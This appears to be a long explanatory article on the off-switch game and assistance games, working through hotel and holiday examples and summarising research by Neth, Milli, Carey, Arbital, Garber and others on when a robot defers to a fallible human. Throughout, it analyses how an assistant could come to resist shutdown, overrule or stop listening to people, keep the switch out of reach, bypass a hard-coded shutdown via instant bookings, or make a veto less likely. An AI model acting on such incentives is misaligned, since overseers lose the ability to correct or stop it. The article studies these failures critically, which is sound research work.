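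Whether Robbie gains by asking depends on which questions a person gets wrong, as well as how many. A noisily rational Harriet with β = 6 gives the wrong answer about 7% of the time over the range from −10 to +90, which is about six times Neth's limit of 1.2%. Robbie still gains about 0.08 points by asking her, because most of her errors concern rooms that hardly matter. Neth's limit therefore applies to people who are as likely to make mistakes on important questions as on trivial ones. Misheard answers are probably like that, and strategic lies may be too, but hesitation between two similar hotels is not.

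Making Robbie less confident than the evidence warrants would make it tolerate more human error, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers against it. They simulate a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer, and vary how uncertain the robot remains after it receives a noisy signal of what the customer wants. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior. Beyond a certain point, extra uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait for approval and makes it less useful. Its value falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

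### Listening without obeying

Robbie can refuse to defer to Harriet and still listen to what she thinks. Neth distinguishes deferring, where Harriet's answer decides what happens, from listening, where Robbie hears her answer and then chooses for itself. Good's theorem covers only listening, and once Harriet can be wrong, listening and deferring can lead to different actions.

With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68 and booking at once is worth 40. Listening is also worth 40, because Robbie would book regardless of what Harriet said. If she always gave the wrong answer, deferring would be worth −0.5, while listening would be worth 40.5, because Robbie could do the opposite of what she said. People's answers may thus remain useful to an expected-utility maximiser even after it has stopped obeying them. Neth calls this "cold comfort".

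His other objection is that some agents would rationally decline even to listen. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes are one example. Suppose Robbie thinks the room is worth either exactly +45, with probability 0.9, or exactly −5, with probability 0.1. It values a gamble by starting from the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. Squaring shrinks the weight on uncertain improvements, so this Robbie is cautious. It values booking without listening at

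−5 + 50 × 0.9² = 35.5.

Now let it listen to a Harriet who errs 2% of the time. After a refusal, the chance that the room is good drops to about 16%. Booking is then worth about −3.8 on the cautious rule, so Robbie would obey. Before she speaks, it can foresee a 0.2% chance of ending up with −5, an 11.6% chance of ending up with nothing, and an 88.2% chance of +45. On the same rule, this is worth

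−5 + 5 × 0.998² + 45 × 0.882² ≈ 35.0.

Robbie does better by not listening to the person's answer. It knows that a refusal would sometimes be a mistake and that, after hearing one, it would be too cautious to book the room.

An ordinary maximiser can end up in the same position if it distrusts its own reasoning. Suppose Harriet never makes mistakes, but Robbie has a probability m of drawing the opposite conclusion from her answer and acting on it. Over the range from −10 to +90, listening is worth 40.5 − 41m. If Robbie estimates the chance of this malfunction at more than 1.2%, it prefers to book without listening.

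Making Harriet's answer binding would stop the robot from ignoring it, but the robot must still choose to ask her, and a confident robot might not do so.

### Other models of a fallible person

Wängberg and colleagues object that a person who chooses at random doesn't belong in game theory, which assumes rational players. They replace the erring Harriet with a rational player whose utility function is uncertain. With some probability she maximises her real utility, and otherwise its negative. Because she has only two options, maximising the negative means choosing the worse one, just as a mistake would, so the payoffs don't change.

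It does let her error rate differ between good and bad actions. Write ε₁ for the chance that she refuses a good room and ε₂ for the chance that she approves a bad one. For the range from −10 to +90, asking beats booking if

40.5 × ε₁ < 0.5 × (1 − ε₂).

(The paper's printed corollary has a misprint that would make booking never better than asking. The inequality here follows from the proof of its main theorem.) Asking is still worthwhile if Harriet approves half the bad rooms but never refuses a good one, but not if she catches every bad room and refuses 2% of the good ones. When a robot is confident in its plan, needless presses of the off switch weaken its reason to defer much more than missed presses do.

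Wängberg and colleagues add two numbers to the three that summarise Robbie's beliefs about the room: the chances that Harriet judges a good room and a bad room correctly. The calculation works only if mistakes are equally likely for large and small values of the same sign, so their claim that the robot's choice depends on these five numbers alone is too strong. With the average error rates of the noisily rational Harriet with β = 6, their formula shows Robbie losing about 1.5 points by asking her, when Robbie in fact gains.

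*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the uncertainty further, to which of two actions the human prefers and whether she will act rationally. The robot must choose between trusting its own belief and trusting her. If a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the general condition simplifies, and a robot that would otherwise act defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

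None of these versions explains where the robot's belief about the human comes from. In the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, the human moves first by sending the robot a set of her choices, such as which option she prefers in each of several pairs. The robot fits a model of her utility to these choices, allowing for noise in them, and then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. As before, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to defer to a fallible person.

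Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated games in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred. This confirms the arithmetic but is a weak test of it, because such a robot is certain by construction and the simulated human makes errors. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as ordinary neural networks. But the robot fails to defer because it acts on a single estimate, and a neural network that output a range of plausible utilities would avoid that problem.

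They also show that the human has no incentive to lie in her message, because the robot wants exactly what she wants. They concede that this can fail in a single round if her choices are noisy. The result doesn't resolve Neth's worry about strategic answers, because they assume that the robot serves only her. For example, a guest who shares an assistant with her colleagues might well exaggerate how much she hates the cheap hotel.

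Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone who must choose between options she can't compare. Harriet might care about both comfort and money but have no fixed rate of exchange between them. If Robbie insists on an answer, she may approve the room on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday. Robbie will read the reversal as an error and trust her less, even though she hasn't misjudged anything. The paper's remedy is to let people say they can't rank the options. Companies that train language models on forced choices between two answers usually don't allow this.

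### Overruling someone who is plainly mistaken

The obvious reply is that a good assistant should overrule a person who is plainly mistaken, so a robot that stops deferring to someone error-prone is working as intended. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) defends a version of this view. It argues that a self-driving car should give way when its owner takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

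In their model, a human gives a robot orders. The robot treats each order as evidence of what she wants and takes the action that looks best on all the evidence so far. They prove that this robot can expect to do at least as well in every round as one that blindly obeys, because obeying is always among its options. They also prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. In Neth's terms, this robot listens without deferring, and its advantage comes entirely from the orders it disobeys.

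That is a good argument against blind obedience, and the toddler shows that nobody wants blind obedience. But it assumes that the robot's model of the person is right, which is false for the assistant with a sign error. The reply also depends heavily on the word "plainly", since Neth's Robbie overrules people who, by its own estimate, are probably right. If Harriet's error rate is 2%, there is an 84% chance that a room she refuses is bad for her. Robbie would book it anyway, because a bad room is worth −5 on average and a good one is worth 45, which makes the average value after her refusal about +2.8. Robbie thinks a refusal is more likely wrong than right only when her error rate passes 10%, so at any error rate between 1.2% and 10% it overrules her without believing that she is mistaken.

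Declining to defer may be sensible for a hotel room. If Robbie has the stakes right, Harriet does better on average with the booking. Neth grants that not deferring can look perfectly reasonable when the robot's prior is reasonable, but he worries about strange priors. The off-switch game was attractive because people find it very hard to write down a correct objective, and with a robot that deferred they wouldn't need to. If the robot defers only when deferring looks best given its prior about their preferences, they have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

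Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The robot is fairly confident that people would accept this and suspects that their answers are not entirely reliable, so it goes ahead without asking. Neth argues that even if such cases were rare, a single irreversible one could be catastrophic, and that misleading answers are too common to assume that failures to defer will be rare.

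The toddler's case differs from these because there is independent evidence that the person's judgement is poor. Before the journey starts, parents and engineers can see that a three-year-old shouldn't control a car, and they can keep a switch for themselves. Robbie has no comparable evidence against Harriet. It discounts her refusal because the refusal conflicts with what Robbie already believed, so the more confident Robbie is, the more readily it treats a correction as noise. A rule that let robots overrule people only on independent evidence of incapacity would apply to the toddler but not to the orange-sky case. An expected-utility maximiser doesn't follow such a rule by default, because its prior also affects its decisions.

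Milli and colleagues advise designers to make robots err on the side of obedience for now. Robbie estimates that having to ask Harriet would lose 0.32 points out of 40 if she errs 2% of the time. That seems a small loss in return for protection against a bad prior. But the loss would give Robbie a reason to get round the requirement, and the off-switch game was supposed to describe a machine with no such reason.

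## The assistant that has learned all it can: deference over time

The off-switch game ends after one booking, but a real assistant would book for Harriet repeatedly and learn something about the next trip from each of her answers. Suppose she visits the same hotel every month, the room is always worth the same to her, and she gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, independently on each trip. Robbie starts with the range from −40 to +60. On the first trip, asking is worth 17.48 and booking at once is worth 10, so Δ is +7.48. If Harriet says yes, the probability that the room is good for her rises to 98.7%, which makes booking worth 29.33 and asking worth 29.00. Δ is now −0.33, so Robbie stops asking after a single answer.

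Lowering Harriet's error rate doesn't give Robbie a reason to defer on the second trip, as long as the rate stays above zero. A no from her would cancel her earlier yes and return Robbie to its original belief, under which booking was worth 10. Robbie would think the room worth booking whatever she said, so it can only lose by letting her decide. If her first answer had been no, Robbie would have asked once more on the next trip and dropped the plan after a second no. With a faultless Harriet, one yes makes Robbie certain and Δ falls to 0.

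These figures cover only the current trip. With many trips ahead, Robbie gains by continuing to ask for somewhat longer, because each answer also improves later bookings. A new hotel or a change in Harriet's tastes would give it a reason to ask again. But if nothing new comes up, Robbie eventually learns too little from her answers to justify handing decisions over to her.

### The argument from fully updated deference

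Critics of assistance games at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned this into a general objection. A fully updated agent is one with no useful evidence left to collect. The argument in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on a reference website about AI alignment, runs as follows:

1. A robot is unsure which of several objectives is the right one. It believes that people's behaviour depends on the answer, so it has a reason to let them stop it.
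2. If their behaviour depends on the right objective, the robot can learn the objective by watching them. It doesn't have to obey them to do this.
3. At some point the robot has collected all the evidence worth collecting. It averages over any doubt that remains, and from then on it acts as if it had one fixed objective.
4. If people still want to stop it, it has the same reason to resist them as any other machine with a fixed objective.
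5. The robot can foresee all this. Even while it is unsure, it has a reason to stay switched on so that it can finish learning and then act on what it has learned.

Without the last step, people could switch the robot off before it finished learning. Arbital supports that step with an example of three candidate objectives, adapted here to holidays. Suppose Robbie the robot is planning a holiday and thinks Harriet wants the seaside, the city or the mountains. It starts booking the seaside and she reaches for the switch, so it learns that the seaside is wrong. If it guesses between the other two, it has an even chance of arranging a perfect holiday, worth 100, or one worth nothing, so guessing is worth 50. If it lets her switch it off, she will book the right kind of holiday herself, but less skilfully, which is worth 70, so of these two options Robbie prefers shutdown.

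But Robbie could also keep the switch out of her reach, notice which guidebook she picks up, and book the holiday worth 100 points. With this option, Robbie accepts shutdown only if resisting and learning would lose more than 30 points.

Arbital concludes that a sufficiently intelligent robot would be exactly as corrigible, or incorrigible, as one that had its final objective from the start. This is plausible for the off switch but too strong for the rest of the robot's behaviour. Robbie doesn't yet know what it will learn, so it has good reason to welcome Harriet's complaints and put off bookings it can't cancel. It has reason to resist only what would stop it learning or acting afterwards. It may not even have reason to try to hide the switch if it would probably fail and failing would make things worse.

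One could try to block the second step by making the robot believe that people's behaviour reveals nothing about the right objective. Arbital points out that this belief would also remove the robot's reason to defer. If Harriet's answers had nothing to do with the value of the room, consulting her would be no more useful to Robbie than tossing a coin. Her veto is useful to him because her behaviour reflects what she wants, but for the same reason he can learn from her behaviour without giving her a veto.

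Arbital suggests that the robot would instead have to believe that its final conclusion will be wrong, even after taking that belief into account. It is hard to see how to build such a robot, because a robot that finds an error in its conclusion normally corrects it and carries on. Arbital compares the difficulty to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Decision theorists disagree about how to reason in that case, and Arbital offers the comparison only as a place to start.

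### Other sources of information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem in the conclusion of their original paper, where they noted that a robot with sources of information other than the human's decision might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

The hotel example shows when this would help. If Harriet is wrong 2% of the time, deferring to her on the first trip is worth 17.48. If Robbie could work out the room's exact value from her old hotel reviews, it could ignore her answer and score 18. Even if the reviews were misleading 1% of the time, it would score 17.74. As before, the reviews could add nothing if Harriet never made mistakes.

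The argument from fully updated deference therefore works only if the robot expects people to make mistakes. In the holiday example, if Robbie believes that Harriet judges every plan correctly, it can tell her that it would like to watch her for a day and then book. If that plan is worth 100 to her and switching Robbie off is worth 70, she will agree. If she refuses, Robbie should conclude that the plan is worse than it thought.

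Russell makes essentially this reply in a short exchange with Yudkowsky, which Scott Alexander published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) Russell treats "do nothing, keep observing" as one more action the robot might propose. He says the robot should announce the action and give the human the chance to switch it off, unless it is certain what she will decide. He asks what the issue is if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

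His reply is correct for a faultless human, because Theorem 1 covers any action, including watching and waiting. The theorem doesn't cover a Harriet who might panic. If there is a 10% chance that she would refuse the plan needlessly, asking is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 70 = 97, so Robbie gains 3 points by not giving her the choice. As Robbie learns more, a refusal becomes more likely to be a mistake, because few of the objectives it still considers possible would give her a reason to refuse. Fully updated deference thus extends the earlier result about fallible people to a robot that keeps learning while the person's error rate stays the same.

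### If the robot has learned the right objective

Suppose Robbie finishes learning and gets everything right. Harriet has a holiday worth 100 instead of 70, and the off switch would only have helped her make a mistake. On this view, a robot that has learned the objective does what people want, so its refusal to be switched off does no harm. Astral Codex Ten calls such a machine a "sovereign", meaning an AI so good that nobody would want to stop or redirect it. Corrigible AI is meant for people who don't expect to build a sovereign on the first attempt.

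Even a robot with the right objective can make mistakes about the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say in a footnote that a robot that knows a person's utility function exactly may still lack some fact that she has, and may choose something she knows to be disastrous. Robbie could know exactly how much Harriet likes the hotel but not that it flooded this morning. So it would still have a reason to listen to her after learning everything about her tastes, though that reason also fades as the robot gets better at finding things out for itself.

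*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) draws a similar distinction between agents that expect oversight to catch their errors and agents that regard both their goal and their own competence as settled. Clark argues that the first kind has a reason to keep the oversight, but for the second, people's power to override it is a disadvantage. Even a settled agent with a perfectly specified goal of human welfare, which would never destroy the people it serves, might reduce the chance that they ever use their veto, since it could do this without hurting anyone. Clark concedes that people disagree about how common such agents are. The argument establishes an incentive but is not a prediction about any existing system.

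Nayebi shows more generally that benefiting people and accepting correction are logically independent, so a machine can do either without the other. Russell's side can therefore argue that a well-informed robot does no harm by refusing to shut down, but this defends a sovereign, a machine that acts on its own judgment of what is good for people. People would still lack the off switch they wanted in case the robot had learned the wrong thing.

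A robot can also become certain of the wrong objective. Suppose Harriet reached for the switch because she wanted to stay at home, but Robbie considers only the seaside, the city and the mountains. She picks up a mountain guidebook to lend to a friend, and Robbie becomes almost certain that she wants the mountains. More evidence only moves probability among the three wrong answers, because staying at home starts with a probability of zero and Bayes' rule can't raise it. Once Robbie is sure of the mountains, it will treat her attempts to switch it off as mistakes. Its refusal is harmless only if the objectives it considers include the right one, or one close enough that acting on it gives her nearly the same result.

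Alexander's own example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour but doesn't know which colour that is. Its makers try to shut it down, arguing that they know the colour and it doesn't. It asks them, they say red, and it no longer needs them. The AI really was uncertain about what people wanted, and it learned the right answer, but it was only uncertain about the colour.

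Russell objects that this could happen only with a prior that gives zero probability to everything except coloured paperclips. He thinks the example merely restates the point that a machine with a fixed, known objective has an incentive to avoid being switched off. His robot would start from a weak prior, which spreads probability widely, and converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops exploring when the expected benefit of more evidence no longer justifies the effort of getting it, which can happen well before it is certain. He also believes that any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle on an objective far from what people value, so maximising it would destroy everything they care about.

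Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about what having the machine learn human values would achieve. Russell says critics undersell this step, and compares it to writing a square-root algorithm instead of guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences. But he says a perfect rule would produce a sovereign, and if its makers left out one line of code, the resulting machine wouldn't let them add it.

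Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. That seems right, but neither Russell nor Yudkowsky settles the question. Russell doesn't give a prior broad enough to include whatever people actually want, and Yudkowsky asserts that every known rule ends in disaster without going through the rules.

Russell also considers a smaller error. If the prior excludes the true objective but includes another that would give people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had, letting the robot proceed is still probably much better for them than relying on their own efforts. Arbital similarly concedes that if the AI's best outcome and ours are close enough, it may have too little to gain from a fight. But Russell's 99.9% measures the value people would get, not how closely the objective resembles the true one, and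 an objective that looks almost right can have terrible results. Suppose three rooms offer Harriet comfort worth 30, 50 and 90 points, and their prices cost her 10, 25 and 100. Their net values are 20, 25 and −10. A robot that knew exactly how much she valued comfort but ignored price would book the third room, the only one that makes her worse off.

### Obedience that falls with learning

Milli and colleagues simulated their robot, which treats orders as evidence and may disobey them, with a correct model and with an incomplete one. In each round, the robot chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten features, like the comfort and price of a room, and its value to the human is a weighted sum of these features. The robot infers the weights from her noisily rational orders. Milli and colleagues drew the weights and features at random and recorded the robot's obedience and autonomy advantage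 in each round. Obedience is the probability that the robot does what she ordered, and the autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects to earn for her compared with a robot that always obeys.

As the robot learned, its obedience fell and its advantage rose. Milli and colleagues prove that this happens with any estimation method that eventually finds the true weights. In the limit, the robot does as well as a perfect decision-maker and follows an order only when the order is optimal, so the human's orders no longer influence what it does. If the human's orders are noisier, the robot learns more slowly but eventually gains more by disobeying.

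The simulation therefore reproduces the decline in deference that the critics describe, and the human benefits from that decline. But it leaves out the incentive to resist early, because the robot's action in one round doesn't affect the next, so the robot can't do anything now to protect its future. The simulation also doesn't include an off switch for the human to use.

Milli and colleagues then gave the robot the wrong set of features. With extra, irrelevant features, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, and still eventually reached the maximum advantage. With features missing, it obeyed less than it should have, even though it had the most to gain from obeying in this case, and it could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order.

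For example, suppose Harriet orders the middle of the three hotel rooms, which is the best for her. If the robot thinks only comfort matters, a positive weight on comfort favours the third room and a negative weight favours the first. No weight makes the middle room best, so the robot won't book it, however often she asks. Milli and colleagues prove that, in general, a robot that acts on its estimate of the weights can't follow an order that no possible weights would justify. The robot can disobey even her first order, before it has learned anything about her.

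How the robot estimates the human's weights also affects when it obeys. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make her orders most probable, without using a prior. Milli and colleagues show that, if the size of its weights is limited, it obeys her first order whenever any robot of this kind would. Misjudging how noisy she is doesn't change its actions, because the error multiplies every weight by the same number and so leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over all the weights it thinks possible, has neither guarantee.

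The first property provides a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders no matter what, and for each one it checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had seen. A robot with the right features should nearly always have obeyed, so if the rate is clearly lower, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary version when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

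This test is sensible and gives the human some protection against a robot that is confidently wrong. But a robot that fails it obeys only because the designers programmed it to. The robot's own model gives no probability to missing features, so a robot that only maximised expected utility under that model would have no reason to adopt the test. A robot could also pass the test even though its model leaves out a feature that rarely affects the early orders. Milli and colleagues recommend giving robots more features than they seem to need, but this helps only if the extras include the important ones.

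### Assistance games in Minecraft

Milli and colleagues worked with a small invented problem, as did most early research on assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used the building game Minecraft, where the assistant had to help someone build a house without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. This allows more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier studies used fewer than 20. Both players gain one point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each incorrect change.

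The assistant, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict the finished house and the human's next actions. It plans by searching through possible sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess. In one comparison by Laidlaw and colleagues, a simulated human working alone had to place or break 245 blocks to complete 90% of the house. With AssistanceZero, the human placed or broke 179 blocks and the pair completed about 93% of the house, of which the assistant built 26 percentage points. An assistant that imitated an expert human helper built only about 3%.

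Laidlaw and colleagues also recruited 16 people to build houses with different helpers. The participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

These results support the idea that a machine can help someone whose goal it has to infer, but they don't test deference or shutdown. The assistant could move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. It couldn't propose a plan and wait for approval, and the human had no off switch for it to accept or disable.

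In the experiment, the assistant came closest to deference when the human corrected it. When it built the walls too high and the human broke a block, it inferred the right height and removed the other blocks above it. Participants praised this in their comments, but Laidlaw and colleagues didn't measure how often it happened. This behavior is also evidence of learning more than of obedience. The assistant removed the blocks because the human's action changed its estimate of the plan. If it had been confident enough in a different plan, it could have put the broken block back.

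Minecraft also can't show what happens when the right objective is missing from those the assistant can represent. Every possible house is an arrangement of the ten block types, and the assistant's predictions cover every such arrangement. The players never want anything outside that set, such as a bridge beyond the grid or a break from the game.

MIRI complained in 2022 that nobody knew how to make modern AI, trained by adjusting a neural network step by step, play assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues have since shown how to do this in a world whose rules the programmers know completely. In his exchange with Russell, Yudkowsky had already granted that people could train powerful systems on clearly defined goals in such worlds. He doubted that they could make a system pursue something in the outside world, where they can't score the result by comparing two grids.

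Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a standard learning method. An assistant trained this way on the shared reward built almost nothing. They got slightly better results by rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, but warned that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more by preventing the human from acting and placing the blocks itself. They don't report seeing this happen. The shared reward doesn't create this incentive, because the assistant earns as much from a correct block that the human places.

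A robot can also keep deferring for many rounds if its deference doesn't come from uncertainty about what people want. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, an AI chooses whether to act or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. Both learn from penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. In a simulated grid containing lava, the AI learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere, and the pair never entered the lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the AI's task and chose at random among the moves that avoided the lava.

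This AI keeps asking near the lava even after it knows what the human likes, because asking still helps it avoid the penalty. But the designers have to decide what counts as unsafe and set the penalties high enough. Overman and Bayati also deliberately let the human intervene only when the AI asks, so if the penalties are wrong, the human can't stop it.

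## The assistant with a sign error and the assistant that sees more than its user

An assistant that is unsure what Harriet wants can still refuse to be switched off, even if she never makes a mistake. This can happen because its uncertainty doesn't cover what it has got wrong, or because it has seen something she hasn't.

### A plus sign in place of a minus

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the robot's code contains an error. The paper's game is abstract, but its numbers fit a hotel booking in which Robbie must choose between a cheap room, worth 1 to Harriet, and an expensive one, worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 if her employer is paying and 1 if she is, so the expensive room is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only Harriet knows which. She tells Robbie which room to book, but Robbie makes the final choice.

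In one out of ten copies of Robbie, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The faulty copy calculates the value of the expensive room as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It has the right probabilities for θ and is uncertain about which value is correct. But both values are higher than 1, so it books the expensive room whatever Harriet says. It also assumes that she gives a random order less than 1% of the time, and it treats an order for the cheap room as one of those random orders.

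The best results Harriet can get are these:

| Robbie's formula | Who pays | Probability | Value to Harriet | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Her employer | 45% | 2 | +0.90 |
| Correct | Harriet | 45% | 1 | +0.45 |
| Sign error | Her employer | 5% | 2 | +0.10 |
| Sign error | Harriet | 5% | −50 | −2.50 |

The total is −1.05, so she would be better off without an assistant.

Carey then adds an off switch. After Robbie has chosen the expensive room, but before the booking goes through, Harriet can order it to shut down. Shutting down is worth 0. The faulty Robbie compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on with the booking. The loss of 2.5 remains, and Harriet still has no strategy with a positive expected value. Theorem 1 doesn't help her, because the faulty Robbie is certain that the expensive room is good and unsure only about how good it is.

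### Wiring in the response

In Carey's next version, the programmers hard-code Robbie to shut down when told to, whatever its calculations favour. Harriet can now order the cheap room every time and order shutdown if Robbie goes for the expensive one anyway. A working copy books the cheap room, worth 1, and a faulty copy shuts down, worth 0. The expected value is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

She could raise this to 1.45 by asking for the expensive room whenever her employer is paying. In either case, the faulty copy stops because the programmers hard-coded the response, not because of uncertainty about her preferences.

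The wiring controls what Robbie does when it receives a shutdown order, but Robbie can still avoid receiving one. Suppose it can use a website that confirms bookings instantly, before Harriet can intervene. The faulty Robbie thinks the expensive room is right in every case, so it expects her to order shutdown only by mistake. The chance of that is below 1%, but Robbie estimates that a lost booking would waste 28 points on average. Avoiding the switch is therefore worth up to 0.28 points to it. If the website costs nothing extra, Robbie uses it, and Harriet again faces the 5% chance of losing 50.

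Carey tries adjusting the rewards instead. If the programmers give Robbie a large reward for shutting down, the working copies shut down too, and Harriet gets nothing. Another option, called utility indifference, is to give Robbie exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's simple version, this works if bypassing the switch slightly lowers Robbie's reward and fails if bypassing it slightly raises the reward, for example because Robbie can use the switch's parts for something else.

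### Errors that the prior covers

A sign error doesn't always do this much damage. If Robbie has the usual range of −40 to +60 upside down, it thinks the room is worth between −60 and +40. It still believes that the room could be good or bad and that Harriet judges correctly, so it expects to gain 8 points by asking her. Harriet answers according to her real preferences and her answer is binding, so she gets the full 18 points. Carey's error is worse because it rules out every case in which the expensive room is a mistake.

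A prior that allowed for the error would include those cases again. Suppose Robbie thinks the plus sign is almost certainly right but gives the minus sign a 1% chance. Harriet orders the cheap room. She would do this deliberately only if the sign should be a minus and she is paying, which had a prior probability of 0.5%. If she gives the wrong order once in 200 times, the order is equally likely to be deliberate or a slip. Robbie therefore thinks there is a 50% chance that the expensive room is worth −50. If the order was a slip, the expensive room is worth about +28 on average. Its overall average is about −11, so Robbie books the cheap room. Robbie would also obey an equally reliable order to shut down, because shutting down is worth 0, which is better than −11.

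Carey accepts that the off-switch theorems apply if the prior and the reward function contain no errors. To rely on them, though, designers would have to make the machine uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so they would have to use approximations. Those approximations would need to be free of bugs and misunderstandings and let the machine learn whatever turned out to be important in every future situation. An incorrect prior could cause the same trouble as the sign error, and a badly chosen discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count, could cause related problems.

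Carey applies this to Milli and colleagues' test for missing features, in which a robot obeys for a while and checks whether its model predicts the person's orders. Suppose a hotel sells refundable and non-refundable rooms, and Harriet always chooses refundable. Robbie's software records both choices as "book", and when Robbie books a room itself, it always gets the non-refundable rate. Robbie predicts all her choices, passes the test, and then books the wrong rate indefinitely. If Robbie confused shutting down with another option in the same way, it could pass the test and then permanently ignore shutdown orders.

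In *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave (2022) study how easily deference in assistance games breaks when the assumptions change. In a comment on the post, Gleave calls Carey's point a real problem but notes that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. Gleave's example is an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. If you ask for chocolate, it might decide you are biased against admitting to such plain tastes. Another commenter replies that standard remedies exist, such as more flexible models and priors that include many different models.

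These remedies would help, and the 1% example suggests that even a little doubt in the right place can be enough. But designers have to put the doubt in the right place, and Carey argues that they can't count on doing so. An off switch is also meant for when everything else has failed, and it serves that purpose poorly if it works only when the prior, the reward function and the list of actions are all free of critical errors.

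Carey accepts that some part of the machine must work correctly, but wants that part to be small. A short, verified module would watch for shutdown commands and override everything else. Even with errors in its reward function or prior, the rest of the system would have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks researchers could describe such a system within the assistance-game framework but doesn't construct one. The instant-booking website shows why this is hard, since a module can work perfectly while the rest of the machine makes sure it is never triggered.

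### An assistant with private information

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) model an assistant without the bugs. It shares the human's objective, and both players reason perfectly from the correct prior, but each sees only part of the situation. In the original off-switch game, Harriet knows everything that Robbie knows.

Their main example involves deleting files. Harriet asks Robbie to write code that will delete some files from her computer, which runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. She knows which, but Robbie doesn't. The code turns out to be either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Robbie can see which, but Harriet can't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following:

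| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Leaving the code alone is worth 0. Robbie can run it, shut down, or ask Harriet.

Suppose Robbie always asks. Harriet doesn't know which kind of code it is, so she decides based on the average value of running it. On version 1.0 that average is −1, so she refuses, which is worth 0. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she approves. Always asking is therefore worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average.

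Now suppose Robbie runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1 on average. With modern code, Harriet refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, for an average of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The two kinds of code are equally likely, so the plan is worth 1.75 on average. Garber and colleagues show that no plan does better.

Harriet always gives the wrong answer about legacy code, refusing code that would work and approving code that fails. Deferring is then worth −0.5 to Robbie and running the code is worth 1, so Δ is −1.5. For modern code, Δ is +2.5. A person who reasons perfectly but lacks a relevant fact can therefore affect the incentive just as a careless person would.

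The example treats acting without asking and disabling the switch as a single move, as the original game does. It therefore shows only that Robbie would sometimes rather not let Harriet decide, and that Robbie would be acting in her interest.

Garber and colleagues argue that this may not be what Harriet wants even if it maximises her payoff in the model, because that payoff might leave out things she cares about. Harriet also can't see the code, so if Robbie doesn't ask her, she can't easily tell whether it has information she lacks or has a sign error.

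### Giving Harriet more information

Garber and colleagues prove that Robbie can always defer to Harriet without loss if its observations add nothing useful to hers. She needs to know only what Robbie knows that bears on the decision, not everything about the situation as in the original game. If instead her observations add nothing to Robbie's, it never needs to ask her.

One might expect Robbie to defer more as Harriet learns more, but this can be false. In another version of the file example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely:

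| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose Harriet can see only the first digit of the version number. She approves on version 2.0 and refuses otherwise. Robbie's best plan is to always ask, which is worth 1 point on average.

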